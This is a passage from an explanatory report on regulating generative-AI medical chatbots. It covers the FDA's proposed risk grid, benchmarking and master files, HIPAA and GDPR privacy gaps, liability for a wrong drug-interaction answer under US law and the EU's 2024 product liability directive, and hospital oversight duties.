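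The FDA suggests that a chatbot's instruction may still count as an instruction even if it adds "talk to your doctor". It is considering higher ratings for products that patients use, because patients may be unable to spot a mistake. It also wants to judge whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general facts and end with advice to act. It would count sending too many people to hospital as a harm, as well as sending too few. Covington notes that the FDA does not link the grid to device classes I to III or specify what evidence each part would require.

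For testing before sale, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach that borrows from the way doctors qualify. Examiners do not put every possible patient in front of a medical student. They test a range of skills, and supervised practice follows. The device equivalent would start with benchmarking of the finished product, as users will meet it, and not of the foundation model alone. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

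- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within scope when users try to push the device out of it, and admitting uncertainty. Refusing too much also counts as a failure.
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses by weight, and clear communication.
- **Generalisability:** consistent answers across repeated runs and rephrased questions, and across patients with different accents, dialects and levels of literacy.
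- **Agentic conduct:** for systems that carry out several steps themselves, safe planning and a human check before irreversible actions.

Separate scores would show that the hypothetical triage app is worse at recognizing emergencies, despite its better overall result. But a public benchmark's questions may have been in a model's training data, or the benchmark may have become too easy to distinguish between good products.

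The maker would then confirm the device's performance clinically. It could run the device on past patients' data, or in "shadow deployment", where the device runs alongside real care without influencing it. It could also use actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study, which the FDA does not expect for every device. Where no single answer is correct, the device's answers might be compared with a panel's consensus or with those of a median clinician. These standards differ enough that the choice between them could decide whether a product passes. Any grader, including an LLM, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer.

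Lenz, a device regulation specialist, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that benchmarking and confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which makers already do. Lenz's more serious objection is that the FDA does not explain how makers should derive acceptance criteria when outputs vary. The hypothetical update shows why this matters, because the same test results pass under one plan and fail under another.

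The FDA suggests voluntary "master files" for third-party models. A foundation model developer would send the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, training data, known failures and performance in different patient groups. It could also commit to giving notice of updates. Device makers could, with permission, cite the file without seeing its contents. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. Developers have little reason to take part, a weakness the FDA recognises by asking what would make a voluntary file useful.

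The FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. A maker could check for declining performance by repeating the original benchmarks at intervals and having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. It could also judge any update against the original benchmark results.

Innolitics strongly favours this exchange, arguing that a study before launch tests one frozen version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics also sells regulatory and engineering services to the companies that would save money. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar exchange, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice. Caution seems right for a triage tool, because monitoring finds a missed emergency only after a patient has received the wrong advice, and may miss it altogether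 if that patient goes to a different hospital. The exchange is easier to defend where mistakes are minor and reversible.

### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA has little direct experience with generative AI devices. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. It had given "breakthrough" status to a handful of generative tools, including some that draft radiology reports, but that status does not authorise their sale.

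UpDoc describes its diabetes app as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use LLMs that talk to patients. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin doses. The FDA's decision summary says that clinicians set each patient's treatment plan. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the discussion paper's definition of a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". The FDA probably does not count UpDoc's app as such a device, because the algorithm, not the LLM, determines the dose. That is a narrow reading of the definition, since patients use the app by talking to it. UpDoc does suggest a practical design for now, in which the LLM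 handles the conversation but does not make the medical decisions.

Some generative products are reaching patients through an FDA pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One of these companies, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. TEMPO is in effect an early trial of accepting less certainty before use, and its results could show whether monitoring catches problems soon enough.

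### Disagreement over the proposals

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). One dispute is over how to use the risk grid. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using the grid's two axes to guide evidence and risk management but opposes using them as a new classification system. It fears that small differences in how companies describe their devices could lead to large differences in regulation, so companies would design around the grid's boundaries. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples.

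The Chamber also opposes treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a medicine today. That is a fair point about the output, but the FDA is concerned that patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", because it implies general, human-like ability, and would prefer tests of defined tasks. The two approaches may differ less in practice, since the FDA would also choose its benchmarks according to the device's intended use.

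Some people outside the industry want the FDA to go further. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not their makers market them for health. The discussion paper covers only products that are already devices, so even a strict version of its ideas would not apply to many of those chatbots.

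The parties disagree more directly about who should be responsible for performance. The FDA asked how to share monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies. Provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because, they say, developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Device makers have resisted broad monitoring duties before. In an earlier FDA consultation on AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed warned against "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements and said that existing quality rules provided strong tools, according to MedTech Dive.

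The providers have the better argument on testing. A hospital cannot easily rerun 1,000 triage cases every time a model changes, and may not know when it has changed. But the maker cannot see which patients were later admitted to intensive care, so it needs the hospital's data to find the emergencies its product missed. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, which in her experience is "not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. Foundation model developers have the least defined role. They can change how a device behaves with a single update, yet would disclose only what they chose to under the master file idea.

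## Privacy, liability and other duties outside device law

Even if a chatbot is not a medical device, the company behind it may have to protect users' data, keep its software secure and pay for harm the chatbot causes. Doctors and hospitals that use the chatbot also have duties. Most of these duties apply to approved devices too, but they make up nearly all the regulation of a general chatbot.

### Who must protect a patient's records

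The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, applies only to certain organisations, not to health information in general. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it. HHS's *Who must comply with HIPAA privacy standards?* explains that the Privacy Rule covers health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, and health care providers who bill or make similar transactions electronically. The rule also applies to "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for these organisations and providers. Congress gave HHS no authority over other kinds of private business.

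Most chatbot companies are in that last group when they deal with consumers. In Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (July 2026), Cohen explained that HIPAA typically does not govern chatbots but does apply when a patient asks a doctor or gets a second opinion.

HIPAA can therefore protect a blood test result in one place and not in another. If a hospital uses a chatbot to draft a letter about the result, it needs a contract that makes the vendor a business associate. OpenAI sells a separate product for this market, ChatGPT for Healthcare, which the law firm Epstein Becker Green describes as having HIPAA-compliant options. Even with that contract, another firm, Holland & Hart, warns that pasting a whole record into a chatbot to write one letter probably shares more than the task requires, although HIPAA's limit on sharing more than necessary does not apply to disclosures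 for treatment. If the patient uploads the same result to an ordinary chatbot, HIPAA does not cover that copy. According to HHS, it also does not cover records that a hospital sends to an outside app at the patient's request, unless the app works on the hospital's behalf.

HealthITSecurity's *Examining Health Data Privacy, HIPAA Compliance Risks of AI Chatbots* quotes a 2023 *JAMA* article that called HIPAA "outdated and inadequate" and said chatbots could not comply with it in any meaningful way. Products built for hospitals have weakened the claim about compliance, but the criticism of the law has become more pressing because so many people now use chatbots that HIPAA does not cover. A 2026 KFF poll cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* found that 19% of US adults use chatbots to interpret lab results or medical tests.

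Clinicians can also take data outside the protected system. Cohen told The Regulatory Review that hospitals should give staff a closed version that sends no queries back to the developer. If that version is too cumbersome, he expects clinicians to use their phones instead, which he said would mean losing HIPAA protections.

Consumers still have some protection. According to Sonoma County's privacy guidance for patients, most health apps outside HIPAA come under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive practices. HHS also lists the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule among the laws that may apply. A company that breaks a privacy promise therefore takes a legal risk. OpenAI, for example, promises not to use ChatGPT Health data for training, CyberScoop reports. But the company writes its own terms, and Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center,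 quoted in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), pointed out that it can change them at any time. Some states go further than federal law, and Cohen gives California's consumer privacy act as an example.

A patient who uploads a full medical record to ask about a sore knee may also hand over an unrelated psychiatric history. *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot* (Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen, 2026) lists privacy violations, discrimination and wider health disparities among the possible risks of such unfiltered uploads. Removing the patient's name may not help much because, as Cohen notes, combining several data sets can often re-identify a person.

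The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data regardless of what kind of organisation holds it. It treats health data as a special category that nobody may process without a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent or the provision of care by someone bound to secrecy. A hospital in Lyon and an American chatbot company that offers its service to people in Lyon must both comply. Users can withdraw consent and ask for deletion, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* likewise notes that LLMs outside device law may still be subject to data-protection and consumer duties. The GDPR closes the gap that HIPAA leaves when a patient uploads a record. It gives less protection to people who click "agree" because they are worried and want an answer,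 and it was not designed to check whether the answer is medically right.

### One wrong answer, three possible defendants

Suppose a hospital installs an LLM tool for answering doctors' questions about drugs. A doctor asks whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, can take a common antibiotic. The answer is yes, but the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. The doctor prescribes the antibiotic and the patient has a serious bleed. The patient might sue the doctor, the hospital or the tool's developer.

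The case against the doctor depends on the standard of care, which requires doctors to follow generally accepted practice in their specialty. Duffourc and Gerke wrote in *Generative AI in Health Care and Liability Risks for Physicians* (2023) that no US court had yet considered an injury caused by reliance on AI-generated information. They thought the standard of care did not then include using "black-box" generative AI to treat patients, so relying on it might be negligent. If such use became common, and especially if the FDA authorised the systems, a doctor might be liable only for accepting an answer that they should have known was wrong.

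Physicians' use of AI has grown. Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians reported using AI, up from 38% in 2023. But the 81% includes 9% who were unsure which uses their practices had adopted, and the survey covered 17 kinds of use, so it cannot show that the profession accepts an LLM's treatment advice. The FDA has not authorised any device that it counts as enabled by generative AI. Whether the profession accepts such advice may not matter much in the warfarin case, because the interaction is well known and a doctor could find it in any drug reference. The doctor would have a better defence if the mistake were subtle enough that a competent colleague would also have missed it.

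Cohen says physicians are ultimately responsible for medical decisions, and that some lawyers see AI as just another tool, like an MRI machine. In practice, few reported cases against physicians have succeeded. Cohen and W. Nicholson Price II think policy analysts have paid too little attention to hospitals. They propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, provided the hospitals can get the information they need to adapt and monitor the AI. They would shift liability to developers who keep that information secret.

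This rightly gives the hospital a reason to act, because it chose the tool and could have tested it on common drug interactions before doctors used it, while an individual doctor sees only one answer at a time. The proposal is harder to apply when the tool's developer bought the model from another company and also lacks the information.

A claim against the developer faces more obstacles in the United States. The patient would first have to persuade a court that the software is a product. Duffourc and Gerke warned that patients who take a chatbot's advice with no doctor or hospital involved might have nobody to hold liable. Even if it was foreseeable that people would rely on the answer, the developer could argue that the patient accepted the risk or contributed to the injury by ignoring its warnings. In an article carried by PBS, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both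 say their health chatbots are no substitute for professional care. Duffourc and Gerke also left open whether the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for other people's content, would protect text that a model produces.

Courts may soon have to answer some of these questions. CBS News has reported on a man who is suing OpenAI over allegedly bad medical advice. As an alternative to lawsuits, Cohen has suggested that AI makers pay into a fund that would compensate patients without proof of fault, as vaccine injury schemes do. The patient with the bleed would be paid sooner and more reliably. But the fund would need another way to penalise careless developers, perhaps by charging them more.

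### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes several of these obstacles. It treats software, paid or free, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Psychological injuries count if doctors recognise them as a medical condition, which could matter for therapy chatbots. A company that sells someone else's software under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes, the strict liability does not cover a user's purely financial losses.

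The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. A correction published in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the previous rules, but DataGuidance explains that a substantial modification made through a software update counts as a new release. An older chatbot could therefore come under the directive if a new model version makes it riskier in ways its maker had not foreseen.

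In the warfarin case, the patient would sue the company that sells the tool and could also sue the developer of the model inside it, since makers of defective components are also liable. That gives foundation model developers a clearer legal role than the FDA's voluntary master files would. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished tool or in the tool maker's instructions. A mistake by the doctor doesn't reduce the seller's liability to the patient, and no contract term can exclude that liability. A court may still reduce the award if the patient was at fault, so warnings keep some value when people use a chatbot on their own.

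The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the bleed. The directive makes this easier in three ways:

- Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the company fails to do so.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
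- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The rule about safety requirements connects liability to device law, because a seller that failed to get a required medical device assessment for its chatbot could face a presumption of defect when a patient is hurt.

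It is unclear when a wrong answer is a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and people know that LLMs make mistakes. A court might accept an occasional error about a rare drug but not a failure to recognise a well-known interaction. The company might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to argue for a well-known interaction, because a short test of common drug pairs would have revealed the failure.

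Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software updates within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety.

National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right said that the AI Act was enough. The centre-right's answer is incomplete because the AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and does not give the patient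 with the bleed a claim for damages.

### What hospitals should do themselves

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations for using AI in care. According to Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, hospitals should notify patients, when appropriate, if AI directly affects their care, and seek consent where relevant. They should also keep testing and monitoring AI tools, more often where the risk is higher, and check for errors, harm and bias across patient groups.

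Notification would be a real change. In a June 2026 Pew survey that Ashoo describes, only 16% of US adults said their health care providers had ever used AI in their care, and 46% did not know.

Hospitals do not yet have to follow the recommendations to be accredited, but Cohen thinks they may be a step towards such a requirement. A requirement would have considerable force, because in almost every state a hospital needs Joint Commission accreditation to bill Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes.

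Cohen and colleagues responded in *JAMA* with an article that Harvard University's *Regulating AI in Healthcare* calls "New Guidance on Responsible use of AI". They called the guidance a good start but wanted changes to ease the burden, especially on small hospitals. People at large hospital systems have told Cohen that vetting one complex algorithm and its introduction can cost $300,000 to $500,000. These estimates are second-hand, and simpler tools should cost less, but most US hospitals are small community hospitals that could not afford many reviews near that price.

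Cohen fears that patients at small hospitals would miss out on AI that might help them most, even though developers may have trained it on their data. He would prefer more central evaluation and sharing of results. The Biden administration proposed private "assurance labs" to vet algorithms against agreed standards, but the Trump administration has signalled that it dislikes this approach. Sharing results makes sense for the warfarin question because the correct answer is the same in every hospital, but each hospital would still have to check how its own doctors use the tool.

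### Cybersecurity, trade secrets and competition

Patients' right to their records can conflict with cybersecurity. If a patient asks a hospital to send records to an outside app, HHS says the hospital can't refuse on the grounds that the app doesn't encrypt stored data. If hackers then steal the records from the app, the hospital is not liable under HIPAA. The EU partly addresses this risk through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers apps and other software but exempts products under the Medical Device Regulation. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a security flaw, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). These warnings may limit the damage from an attack, but they can't recover records that have already been stolen.

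Secrecy is probably the intellectual property problem that matters most to hospitals. A hospital with many frail patients on blood thinners needs to know whether the developer tested its tool on similar patients, but the developer may treat its training and test data as a trade secret. Under Cohen and Price's proposal, a developer that kept this information secret would take on the hospital's liability. The EU directive lets a court order disclosure while protecting the information's confidentiality, which helps a patient who is already injured but comes too late for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool.

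Control of medical records can also affect competition. Jennifer King of Stanford told Healthcare Brew that Epic, a large supplier of electronic record systems, is training its own LLM on patient records. Rivals without such data could struggle to build an equally good product, and hospitals that already use Epic's systems might have little choice. Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* explains that US law penalises companies that block people from records they are entitled to see. Patients can therefore take their data to a competitor, but the records lose their HIPAA protection if that competitor is a consumer chatbot.
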